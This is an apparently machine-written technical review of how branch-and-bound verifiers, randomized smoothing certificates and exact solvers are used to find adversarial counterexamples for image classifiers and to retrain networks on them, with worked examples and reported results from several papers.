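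The chance of drawing subproblem i depends on its lower bound LBᵢ:

pᵢ is proportional to exp(−T · LBᵢ) if LBᵢ < 0, and is 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues set T to 0.1. For bounds of −5, −1 and +0.5, the weights are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 and 0, which give probabilities of about 0.60, 0.40 and 0. This only mildly favors more negative bounds, since the first subproblem's bound is five times as negative as the second's but the first is only 1.5 times as likely to be drawn. With T = 1, the first subproblem would have a probability of 0.98.

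The beam search doesn't have to fix every neuron, because BaB-Attack can give a partly fixed subproblem to an exact solver. It takes some of the sampled subproblems, keeps the neuron states fixed so far, and has the solver work on the remaining mixed-integer programs. These are much smaller than the original program, and the time limit for each is between 30 seconds and six minutes, depending on the network. The beam search never returns to the subproblems it dropped, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

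Both searches share a pool of candidates, which are inputs in the perturbation region with small positive margins. A version of PGD that varies its starting points initially fills the pool. The certifier and the exact solver add candidates as they run, and the pool keeps those with the lowest margins and distinct on/off patterns. Running a candidate through the network gives its complete pattern.

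The downward search uses the pool for diving, which means fixing many neurons at once without examining the alternatives. If nearly all the candidates have a neuron in the same state, a counterexample probably does too, so BaB-Attack fixes that state before calling the solver. In the experiments, it fixed a neuron this way only if all the candidates had it in the same state.

The upward search is a large neighbourhood search. It starts from one candidate's on/off pattern, frees the neurons whose states differ between candidates, and uses the solver to find the lowest margin it can by changing only those neurons. Zhang and colleagues found that running PGD again from the candidates didn't help, because PGD or something stronger had already optimised them. The solver can switch many neurons at once, so it can reach a linear piece that small gradient steps would not reach.

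The paper sets the disagreement threshold at 0, which taken literally would free every neuron. Presumably BaB-Attack frees a neuron if at least one candidate disagrees. In that case, the neighbourhood contains every pattern that keeps the states all the candidates share, and diving explores the same set after the beam search has narrowed it.

### Results on images that other attacks could not break

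Zhang and colleagues started with all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. They ran two forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the correctly classified images that these attacks could not break, and counted the ones it could not certify as hard instances.

Two networks from certified training had one hard instance between them, so they dropped out of the comparison. On the other six, BaB-Attack competed with a generic solver working on the full mixed-integer program. Each had an hour per image and eight processor cores. The times are averages over runs that finished within the hour:

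| Network | Hard instances | Broken by generic solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| B (MNIST) | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C (CIFAR-10) | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D (CIFAR-10) | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E (CIFAR-10) | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

In total, BaB-Attack broke 88 of 3,200 hard instances (2.8%), and the generic solver broke 56. On the three networks where they broke the same number, BaB-Attack's only advantage was speed, partly because it ran on a graphics processor, which the generic solver could not use.

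The new counterexamples barely change the measured robustness. On network B, which had a certified accuracy of 67.46%, BaB-Attack lowered the attack accuracy from 73.62% to 73.30%. On network A, the gap between certified and attack accuracy shrank more in proportion, from 0.47 to 0.27 percentage points. The paper's main text groups network F with the adversarially trained networks, but its appendix lists the network as ordinarily trained, so the 26 successes on it may be weak evidence about networks trained to resist attacks.

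Even so, searches in input space rarely find these counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues ran six more attacks on the same 3,200 images. The most successful, a random search called Square that changes square patches of the image, found counterexamples for four images on network A and three on B. These attacks ran for seconds or less, a shorter time than BaB-Attack had, but every image had already survived hundreds of thousands of PGD steps. BaB-Attack is therefore useful for the few images that remain after faster attacks. When it succeeded, it took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, depending on the network.

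### Which part finds the counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues also switched parts of BaB-Attack on and off:

| Version | Network A, of 20 images | Network B, of 616 images |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by the certifier | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| All parts | 20 | 32 |

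The counts for network A cover only 20 of the 47 hard instances, apparently the images that the complete attack breaks. Guidance from the certifier doubled the number of successes on those images, but added only two on the larger network B. The search is random and the table gives a single count for each version, so a difference of two could easily be due to chance.

Neighbourhood search made the largest difference on network B, where it raised the count from 6 to 31. Diving found far fewer counterexamples there, and it searches a subset of the same patterns if neighbourhood search frees only the neurons on which candidates disagree. The states that near misses share were probably a better guide than the certifier's bounds. But no version runs neighbourhood search alone, so the table doesn't show whether the beam search was needed. The certifier may also have helped indirectly by adding candidates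 to the pool.

### Why the best order for a proof can be a poor one for an attack

A certifier must resolve every subproblem to finish a proof. Certifiers generally split the open subproblem with the lowest bound first, because that bound is also the lower bound for the whole region, and splitting that subproblem is the only way to raise it. This makes the search tree wide and shallow, since subproblems with few fixed neurons have the most relaxation error and therefore tend to have the lowest bounds.

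An attack needs to find only one subproblem that contains a counterexample. An attack that relies on exact solves must also search deep enough that few free neurons remain and the solver can finish. BaB-Attack's beam search reaches that depth quickly. It compares only subproblems with the same number of fixed neurons, so shallow ones have no automatic advantage.

*FocusBranch* (2026) describes the same conflict in a certifier for perturbations that change a limited number of pixels. FocusBranch processes subproblems level by level so it can bound many in one batch. This speeds up proofs but can delay the deep subproblems where an exact solver might quickly find a counterexample. In the experiments, other tools searched for counterexamples before FocusBranch started.

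### A candidate from every failed bound

An attack can sometimes find a counterexample before fixing many neurons on or off, because a failed bound supplies an input worth testing. The linear function that bound propagation produces is lowest at a corner of the input region, x*, which is a real input. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, run x* through the network once for each subproblem and stop if the real margin is below zero.

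On the example network, this succeeds before any split. The linear bound is −0.5 − x₁, which is lowest at x₁ = 1. The bound doesn't depend on x₂, and the formula that Ferrari and colleagues use sets x₂ to −1 in that case. The margin at x* = (1, −1) is −0.5, so x* is a counterexample.

With b = 2.5, the bound is −0.5 but the margin at x* = (1, −1) is +0.5, so x* is not a real counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses such false counterexamples to choose the next neuron to split. Its method works inside α,β-CROWN and looks for neurons whose relaxation is loose at x*. In the example, the first neuron receives 0 and should output 0, but its chord allows 1. The second receives 2, and its real output and chord are both 2. The first neuron causes the whole error, so it is the one to split.

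A neuron with a narrower input range can cause a larger error. Li and colleagues compare one neuron whose input lies in [−2, 18] with another whose input lies in [−4, 4]. If x* sends 8 to the first, the chord exceeds the real output by 1, and if it sends 0 to the second, the excess is 2. Splitting on the wider neuron would therefore remove the smaller error. They report smaller search trees and shorter running times than with earlier rules for choosing neurons. They measured verification as a whole, so the benefit for finding counterexamples is less clear.

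### ABONN and Oliva

A program can also change which subproblem it examines next. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, present ABONN, which gives each unverified subproblem a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · (number of fixed neurons / number of neurons) + (1 − λ) · (bound / lowest bound).

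They set λ to 0.5. A negative bound is stronger evidence of a counterexample when many neurons are already fixed, because less relaxation error remains that could explain it.

ABONN uses the score in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its effort between promising branches and neglected ones. Starting from the whole problem, it repeatedly moves to the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln N / n).

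R is the highest score found in that child's branch, N is the number of subproblems already explored under the parent, and n is the number under the child. The second term is larger for less-explored branches, and c = 0.2 controls its weight. When ABONN reaches an unsplit subproblem, it splits it in two, bounds both parts, tests their candidate inputs and passes the new scores back up the tree.

Fukuda and colleagues compared ABONN with a baseline that used the same bounds and neuron choices but took subproblems in the order they arrived. Each program had 1,000 seconds per problem. On two MNIST networks, ABONN solved 149 problems and the baseline solved 154. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 problems, while the baseline solved 76 and α,β-CROWN solved 110. All three ran on an eight-core machine, apparently without the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN is designed to use.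 Neither ABONN nor the baseline starts with a gradient attack, so PGD may have been able to find some of ABONN's counterexamples in seconds.

The search order should save time only on problems that have a counterexample. A proof has to close every branch, and if the choice of neuron depends only on the states already fixed, every order leads to the same subproblems. However, on one CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was also faster on robust problems. Fukuda and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that the search order had led to better choices of neurons. That explanation requires the choice to depend on more than the fixed states, so the result needs further study before it can be credited to the search order.

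*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) keeps the score but simplifies the search. Its program, Oliva, has two versions. The greedy version always takes the subproblem with the highest score. The other chooses some branches at random, fewer as the search goes on, so that a misleading score can't keep it in the wrong part of the tree. Across 690 problems, the greedy version solved 539 and the partly random version 510, compared with 276 for the baseline. In a comparison on 34 problems, the partly random version also found counterexamples that ABONN missed, but it had several runs with different random choices while ABONN had one.

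### Whether a very negative bound signals a counterexample

BaB-Attack, ABONN and Oliva all rely on the assumption that a more negative bound makes a counterexample more likely. This assumption can fail, as it does in the example network. Fixing the first neuron on gives a bound of −1.5 and fixing it off gives −0.5, but the true minimum is −0.5 in both cases, so the difference between the bounds is entirely relaxation error. With b = 2.5, the case with the worse bound is still unverified even though it contains no counterexample.

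A subproblem's lower bound depends on both its true minimum margin and how loose the relaxation is. The bound is therefore a useful guide for the search only if the looseness is similar across the subproblems being compared. That is more plausible when the subproblems have the same number of fixed neurons than when one has many more than the other.

ABONN's score is meant to correct for depth, but it hardly does so on large networks. With 6,244 neurons and λ = 0.5, fixing 40 neurons adds about 0.003 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5. The greedy version of Oliva therefore comes close to splitting the subproblem with the worst bound first, an order that the BaB-Attack paper describes as unsuitable for attacks. It can still beat the baseline because the baseline is even slower, and because Oliva tests a candidate input from every subproblem and so doesn't have to fix most of the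 neurons first.

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues varied λ on 25 problems from one CIFAR-10 network. At λ = 0, the program chooses subproblems by their bound alone. At λ = 1, it chooses by depth alone, so it keeps going deeper and picks at random between two parts of the same split. The average speed-up over the baseline ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 across the values they tried and was highest at λ = 0.5, so the program kept most of the gain even when it ignored the bound in choosing what to explore. This is good evidence that taking subproblems in order of arrival is a slow way to find counterexamples, but much weaker evidence that the subproblem with the worst bound is the one to search.

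In the ablation of BaB-Attack, the bounds also helped clearly on the small network but hardly at all on the larger one. A search can rely less on the bound by also evaluating the real margin at x*. If the bound is very negative but the real margin is well above zero, the bound is probably loose, though a counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the subproblem.

Tighter relaxations make the bound more informative. Ferrari and colleagues add constraints that cover several neurons together. In the example, the separate triangles allow the two outputs to sum to 3, but no input in the square makes their sum exceed 2. Adding that limit raises the bound to the true minimum, so the bound is then negative only if a counterexample exists.

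### Verdict boundaries and the trade-off with proof

The most recent of these search methods speeds up proofs instead. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, observe that the bound usually rises each time a certifier fixes another neuron along a path. The subproblem is proved when the bound reaches zero, at a point on the path called the verdict boundary. A standard certifier computes a bound at every step up to that point, but their program, BMiner, skips ahead by fixing several neurons at once.

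One version doubles the length of its jumps until it passes the boundary, then searches backwards by halving the interval. The other extrapolates from the bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −4 with no neurons fixed and −2.5 with three fixed, it has risen by 0.5 per neuron, so the program tries eight next, where it predicts a bound of zero. If the guess is wrong, it updates the slope and tries again.

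The method relies on the bound never falling as splits are added along a path. Ren and colleagues checked this in α,β-CROWN, where the bound can fall because α,β-CROWN adjusts its relaxations after each split. On four of the five networks tested, at least 97% of paths had no drop in the bound, compared with 72% on the fifth. The extrapolating version reduced average running time by 17 to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN.

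A path that contains a counterexample has no verdict boundary, because no valid bound on it can rise above zero. As Ren and colleagues write the algorithm, BMiner reports a violation only after it has fixed every neuron and still has a negative bound. It therefore has little to offer an attack, as their totals for 500 problems show:

| Program | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
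| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found the most counterexamples and completed the fewest proofs. We would expect this if each search order favours either counterexamples or proofs, but the programs also compute bounds differently, so search order may not explain the whole difference.

α,β-CROWN found only seven counterexamples here, compared with more than a thousand in the 2026 verification competition, which used different problems and gave the tool a graphics processor. SuperSimple came fairly close to α,β-CROWN's competition count without any splitting, so most of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples there probably didn't require a search over neuron states either. The competition total combines counterexamples from an opening attack with those found during branch and bound, so it doesn't measure how well the tool finds them by branch and bound.

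## Using certified radii to find the nearest counterexample

The attacks described so far look for any counterexample in a region of fixed size. A harder task is to find the counterexample closest to the clean input, which shows how little an attacker needs to change. A certifier can help, because if it proves that the network's answer stays constant within some radius of that input, the nearest counterexample must be at least that far away.

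For the example network with b = 1.5, the margin first reaches zero at (0.75, 0), so the nearest counterexamples are just beyond a distance of 0.75. On a square of half-width r around the clean input, the IBP bound is 1.5 − 4r and the linear bound is 1.5 − 3r. IBP therefore certifies squares up to a half-width of 0.375, and the linear bound certifies them up to 0.5.

### Randomised smoothing

Most work on this kind of search uses a certifier based on random noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a smoothed classifier from any classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the original is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a counterexample is now an input that the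 smoothed classifier gets wrong.

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class under the noise and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.92) is about 1.41. With two classes, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

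The proof covers every classifier with the same p_A at the clean input. For a perturbation in a given direction, the one whose majority class changes soonest has a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction. Moving the input a distance d towards this boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by d/σ, so the majority class changes when d reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also prove that these probabilities alone cannot certify a larger radius.

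On the example network with σ = 0.5, the clean input is misclassified about 7.9% of the time when noise is added. So p_A is about 0.921 and R is about 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.705. Along the x₁ axis, the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at about x₁ = 0.723. R is close to this value because the boundary there is nearly straight.

For a real network, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower limit on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is just under 4σ. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, but the method works with any network design. On ImageNet, it reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy.

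These radii are not directly comparable with the ε used earlier, which limits each coordinate separately. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a conversion in which a certified ball of radius R in d dimensions guarantees only a box of half-width R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness to changes of up to about 2.3/255 in every value at once.

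### The Certification Aware Attack

*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents the Certification Aware Attack (CAA), which uses certified radii to set its step lengths. At each point, the attack estimates the certified radius and the class probabilities under noise. It takes its direction from the gradient of the gap in probability between the two most likely classes. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so the attack uses a differentiable approximation instead.

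Until the network's prediction changes, CAA keeps a list of the balls it has certified for the original class. It searches along its chosen direction for the shortest step that ends outside all of them, then lengthens that step by a small fraction δ.

Once the answer has changed, the certificates serve the opposite purpose. The current point is a counterexample, and its certified ball contains only points with the same wrong answer. CAA can therefore move back towards the clean input by slightly less than the radius and still have a counterexample, apart from the small chance that a sampled certificate is wrong. It repeats this to shrink the perturbation. (As printed, the formula for this step has the wrong sign and would move the point away from the clean input.)

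With δ = 0.05 and exact probabilities, the first step on the example network is 0.705 × 1.05 = 0.740 to the right. PGD on the original network never leaves the clean input, but smoothing removes the flat spot because some noisy copies land where the network is wrong. At (0.740, 0), the smoothed classifier's answer has changed, with a certified radius of about 0.016. Moving back by 95% of that radius reaches about (0.725, 0), only 0.002 beyond the point where the answer changes.

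A step must leave the ball to reach a counterexample, because every point inside keeps the original answer. But leaving the ball doesn't guarantee a counterexample, because the certificate doesn't cover the points outside. A step of 0.740 to the left also leaves the ball, but the smoothed classifier is still correct at (−0.740, 0). CAA has to get the direction from the gradient, which can point in the wrong direction, as it can in PGD.

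### Smaller perturbations, but fewer successes on ImageNet

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers on three datasets. For each attack, they took the settings with a success rate above 90% and chose the one that gave the smallest perturbations relative to the certified radius. If no setting exceeded 90%, they chose the one with the highest success rate.

| Dataset, σ | Success rate, CAA / PGD | Median perturbation, CAA / PGD | Median excess over certified radius, CAA / PGD | Median seconds, CAA / PGD |
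|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

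On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CAA found somewhat smaller perturbations than PGD at nearly the same success rate and in less time. The Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack needed much larger perturbations. DeepFool, a simpler gradient attack, took less than 0.1 seconds on these datasets, but its median perturbation on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 was 2.44.

The ImageNet medians are harder to compare because each attack's median covers only the images it broke. If CAA failed on the more robust images, that alone would lower its median. Cullen and colleagues also report that CAA found the smallest perturbation for 63% of images at σ = 1.0. But CAA broke only 52% of the images at that setting and PGD broke 91%, so CAA could have found the smallest perturbation for at most 57% of the images that at least one attack broke. The 63% must therefore exclude at least some of CAA's failures. PGD's ImageNet settings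 also came from only 50 images, compared with 500 on the other datasets.

CAA also failed more often on networks trained with MACER, a method that enlarges certified radii. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, CAA broke 59% of the images and PGD broke 98%.

It isn't clear how much of CAA's advantage comes from the certificates. PGD, as described, has no stage for shrinking a perturbation. A simple one would bisect the line between PGD's counterexample and the clean input, using only the predicted class at each point, but the comparison doesn't include this.

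Three of the four upper limits on step length that Cullen and colleagues tried were below 0.4, while the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 suggest certified radii of around 0.5. With such a limit, a step from the clean input often ends inside the certified ball, where it cannot find a counterexample. They found that the step-length limit affected the trade-off between success rate and perturbation size more than any other setting did.

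They also attacked a small MNIST network certified with IBP and again reported an advantage over PGD, though they didn't fully explore either attack's settings.

### Exact search for the minimum distance

CAA moves back towards the clean input from whichever counterexample it finds first, so it can miss a closer one in another direction. An integer program can find the closest counterexample by minimising the distance instead of the margin, but only for small networks.

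In *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues use an attack to shrink that program. Their tool, Agrify, first runs PGD. If PGD finds a counterexample at distance ε̂, the nearest one cannot be farther away, so the search needs to cover only the box of half-width ε̂. More neurons are stable in the smaller box, so the program needs fewer on/off variables. In their worked example, it needs only one on/off variable for three neurons.

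On the example network, PGD's counterexample at (0.95, 0.1) only reduces the half-width from 1 to 0.95. Both neurons receive 0 at the clean input, so they remain unstable in a box of any size and the program keeps both variables. The solver then finds the minimum distance of 0.75.

Zhu and colleagues tested 100 MNIST images on each of four networks, with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel. MIPVerify also searches for the minimum distance, while Venus stops at any counterexample within the limit:

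| ReLUs in network | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 s | 1,452 s | 50 s |
| 60 | 566 s | 2,262 s | 67 s |
| 1,024 | 24,731 s | 69,054 s | 5,032 s |
| 500, trained for robustness | 1,028 s | 36,495 s | 36,377 s |

Agrify was 3 to 36 times as fast as MIPVerify, which is good evidence that PGD's result makes the exact search easier. Venus was faster than Agrify on three of the networks, so anyone who just needs a counterexample within the limit has little reason to look for the nearest one.

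By default, Agrify checks only the class with the second-highest score at the clean input. The minimum it finds is exact for that class, but another class may have a closer counterexample.

### Measuring certificates and keeping them secret

A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest counterexample, and the distance to any counterexample is an upper limit. Cullen and colleagues therefore propose using CAA to measure how tight certificates are. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the median counterexample was 56% farther away than the certified radius. That gap reflects both how loose the certificate is and how far the attack falls short of finding the nearest counterexample, and only an exact search could separate the two.

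Some of the looseness may be avoidable. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities alone, but a certifier could use more information about the network. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues that the current limits come from the certification methods rather than from smoothing itself.

Cullen and colleagues also see a security risk, since an attacker can use a published certificate to rule out perturbations too small to change the predicted class. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, because anyone who has the class probabilities and σ can calculate the radius. In some of their tests, an attacker who overestimated σ by 50% could still find smaller perturbations.

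The case for keeping certificates secret is weaker than the case for using CAA as a measuring tool. The attacker in the experiments could compute gradients through the model, and someone with that much access can usually add the noise and calculate the certificates without the owner's help. Secrecy would matter most against attackers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, but Cullen and colleagues left testing that protection to future work.

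### Certified wrong answers

A certificate can also mislead anyone using it to judge whether an answer is right. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed this in *Breaking certified defenses* with the Shadow Attack, which looks for misclassified images with large certified radii. It makes changes that are large in total but smooth across the image, with little effect on the colour balance, so people are unlikely to notice them. To attack a smoothed classifier, it optimises the image until noisy copies of it get the same wrong label.

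On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. They also had larger radii at the other three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, the altered images had almost the same radii as the originals at σ = 0.25 and smaller radii at 0.5 and 1.0. For small CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds at ε = 8/255, an average of 33% of the altered images were both misclassified and certified, while 28% of the originals were both correctly classified and certified.

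These certificates are true because the altered image lies outside the ball around the original, and the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around the altered image. By contrast, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a real failure, in which a bug made another group's certifier approve any input whose class scores were all equal, whatever the perturbation size.

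Certified accuracy on a labelled test set avoids the problem because it counts only correct answers, but in use nobody knows the correct class in advance. Cullen and colleagues therefore argue in *Position* that describing certificates as guarantees can create false confidence. They acknowledge the view that partial protection is still an improvement, but they think users are likely to neglect other defences. Their warning about how people describe certificates is reasonable, though they offer no measurements of how users respond.

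### Training on the nearest counterexamples

Neither the CAA paper nor the Agrify paper includes a training experiment. Cullen and colleagues say CAA can be used during training, and Zhu and colleagues say only that they believe minimally perturbed examples can help.

The closest result is probably a 2019 experiment by Salman and colleagues, who trained a smoothed classifier on counterexamples to itself. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits them with state-of-the-art certified radii. When Ghiasi and colleagues tested one of these classifiers on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the mean radius for unaltered images was 0.60, up from 0.47 for the ordinary smoothed classifier, but the mean for Shadow Attack images was still higher, at 0.65.

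The nearest counterexample also may not be the best one for training. It lies almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero, whereas adversarial training is meant to use the point with the highest loss in the region. On the example square, the nearest counterexamples are just beyond (0.75, 0), while the margin falls to −0.5 along the edge x₁ = 1.

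## Adding the counterexamples to the training data

A counterexample needs no new human label, because it takes the label of the clean input at the centre of its region. The simplest way to train on counterexamples is a loop:

1. Search the perturbation regions of some training inputs for counterexamples.
2. Label each counterexample and add it to the training data.
3. Retrain the network on the clean data and the counterexamples together.
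4. Search the regions again, this time against the retrained network, and return to step 2 if anything turns up.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, used such a loop on a network that detects cars. Their program pastes cars onto pictures of roads, labels each picture from the positions where it placed the cars, and keeps only the pictures that the network gets wrong. Ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating or cropping training pictures, doesn't depend on what the network has already learned.

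### Repairing the example network

Suppose b is the only number in the example network that training can change, and the penalty on a counterexample is the amount by which its margin falls below zero. With b = 1.5, PGD from (0.2, 0.1) finds (0.95, 0.1), where the margin is −0.4. Retraining raises b to 1.9, which brings that margin to zero and removes the penalty. The next PGD run goes past the old counterexample to (1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.1. Retraining raises b to 2, and a third search finds no counterexample because the lowest margin in the square is now 0.

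The network is now robust on the square, but IBP's bound on the whole square is −2 and the linear bound is −1. To prove robustness on the whole square in one calculation, the linear bound would need b = 3 and IBP would need b = 4. Training on real counterexamples can't raise b that far, since none exist once b reaches 2.

Splitting the square doesn't help IBP either. On any box that touches the edge x₁ = 1, IBP's bound is the negative of the box's height, so it stays negative however small the box gets. If the certifier uses linear bounds and splits on the neurons' states instead, it verifies the square with five bounds, as it did for b = 2.5.

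IBP fails here partly because training requires a margin of only 0 at a counterexample on the edge. If it required 0.5, training would stop at b = 2.5, and IBP could certify the square in 13 calculations.

### Weighing counterexamples against clean data

Raising b also changes the network's answers outside the square. Suppose the training data include a clean input of the other class at (0.3, 1.4). With b = 1.5, f is −0.2 there and the network classifies the input correctly, but with b = 2, f is 0.3 and the network gets it wrong.

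No value of b satisfies both requirements, because the clean input needs b below 1.7 and the counterexample needs b to be at least 2. If both errors count in proportion to their size, training settles at 1.7 when the clean input has the larger weight and at 2 when the counterexample does. A network with more trainable numbers might satisfy both.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, set the weights automatically. Their program retrains on the original data with the loss

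clean loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(xᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the i-th counterexample and μᵢ is its weight. Each weight starts at 1. If the network still gets a counterexample wrong after a round of training, the program doubles that counterexample's weight and trains again. When it has removed them all, it searches for new ones, and it calls a certifier only when this faster search finds nothing.

They tried the program on an MNIST network that had undergone certified training and had a clean accuracy of 97.8%. Making the network robust around one image, with ε = 0.03, succeeded in all 100 attempts but lowered the median clean accuracy to 96.0%, or about 180 fewer correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Making it robust around ten images at once lowered the median to 93.1%. A competing program, nRepair, kept more accuracy (97.3%) but succeeded on only 84 of the 100 single images and on none of the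 groups of ten.

On a CIFAR-10 network, median clean accuracy rose from 58.6% before repair to 69.6% after. This gain doesn't show that the counterexamples helped, because the repair also includes further training on the original data, and the network had probably not finished learning from those data. Separating the two effects would require giving a second copy of the network the same extra training without counterexamples.

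### Stored and fresh counterexamples

A stored counterexample becomes stale as the network changes. In the example, (0.95, 0.1) stops contributing to the loss when b reaches 1.9, although the network still fails along the edge. Adversarial training avoids this because it runs each attack against the current network.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) supports using fresh examples. In its experiments, adversarial training clearly improved robustness to two kinds of attack, while two data-augmentation methods reduced it. The augmented inputs were not necessarily counterexamples, so this doesn't show that storing counterexamples is harmful. *NLP Verification* (2024) makes the milder claim that data augmentation is efficient but may not help against stronger attacks.

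Rechecking old counterexamples takes almost no time and shows whether later training has undone an earlier repair. A sensible approach is to keep them all, both as tests and in the loss, and to add new ones after each search.

### How many to add, and how different they should be

Ten counterexamples from one region may be nearly identical images, which act like one counterexample with ten times the weight. Dreossi and colleagues therefore define a distance between pictures. They count differences in background and car model, and add the straight-line distance between the remaining settings, such as the cars' positions and the brightness. To spread the pictures out, they choose settings from a low-discrepancy sequence, which fills a space more evenly than random points.

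A search guided by the counterexamples it has already found is faster but tends to find similar ones. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit with several sampling methods, recommends passive sampling to find diverse counterexamples and active sampling to find similar ones efficiently.

Another way is to divide the region and search each part. Smith (2020), in *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*, does this to collect many well-distributed counterexamples for retraining. For the example network, searching the four boxes with x₁ ≥ 0.5 would give one counterexample from each, spread along the edge. But diverse counterexamples help only if they require different changes to the network. These four would add nothing to the training of b, because the margin is −0.5 everywhere on that edge.

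A record of the failures can show which features they have in common. Dreossi and colleagues keep an "error table" that lists the car model, surroundings, brightness and other features of each misclassified picture. If most failures involve white cars on forest roads, the program can produce more pictures of that kind. This makes the next counterexamples easier to find but less diverse.

### Certifier-made examples in active learning

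In *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025) used a certifier to make up to ten training examples from each labelled image. Active learning is a way of training with few labels. A program repeatedly chooses images for a person to label, then retrains the network on the enlarged set. Extra examples are attractive here because they need no further labelling.

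For each chosen image, the certifier Marabou searches for an input within ε at which the network's answer changes to the class with the second-highest score. The program then excludes a small interval around that input and queries Marabou again. For example, if one coordinate of that input was 0.5, the next query can require that coordinate to be below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. If Marabou finds nothing, the program slightly increases ε.

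The exclusion only guarantees that the inputs differ. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so two distinct inputs could become identical when saved in that format.

Spiegelman and colleagues compared these inputs with up to ten from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack. They measured clean accuracy over 20 rounds of labelling and summarised it as the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is roughly the average accuracy over all the rounds. Three of the methods they used to choose images were BADGE, which looks for large and varied gradients, DFAL, which looks for images close to the decision boundary, and random choice:

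| Choice of images | Extra examples | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADGE | None | 0.825 | 0.729 | 0.372 |
| BADGE | FGSM | 0.871 | 0.773 | 0.364 |
| BADGE | Certifier | 0.874 | 0.781 | 0.382 |
| DFAL | None | 0.836 | 0.716 | 0.366 |
| DFAL | FGSM | 0.872 | 0.768 | 0.366 |
| DFAL | Certifier | 0.868 | 0.763 | 0.377 |
| Random | None | 0.808 | 0.720 | 0.371 |
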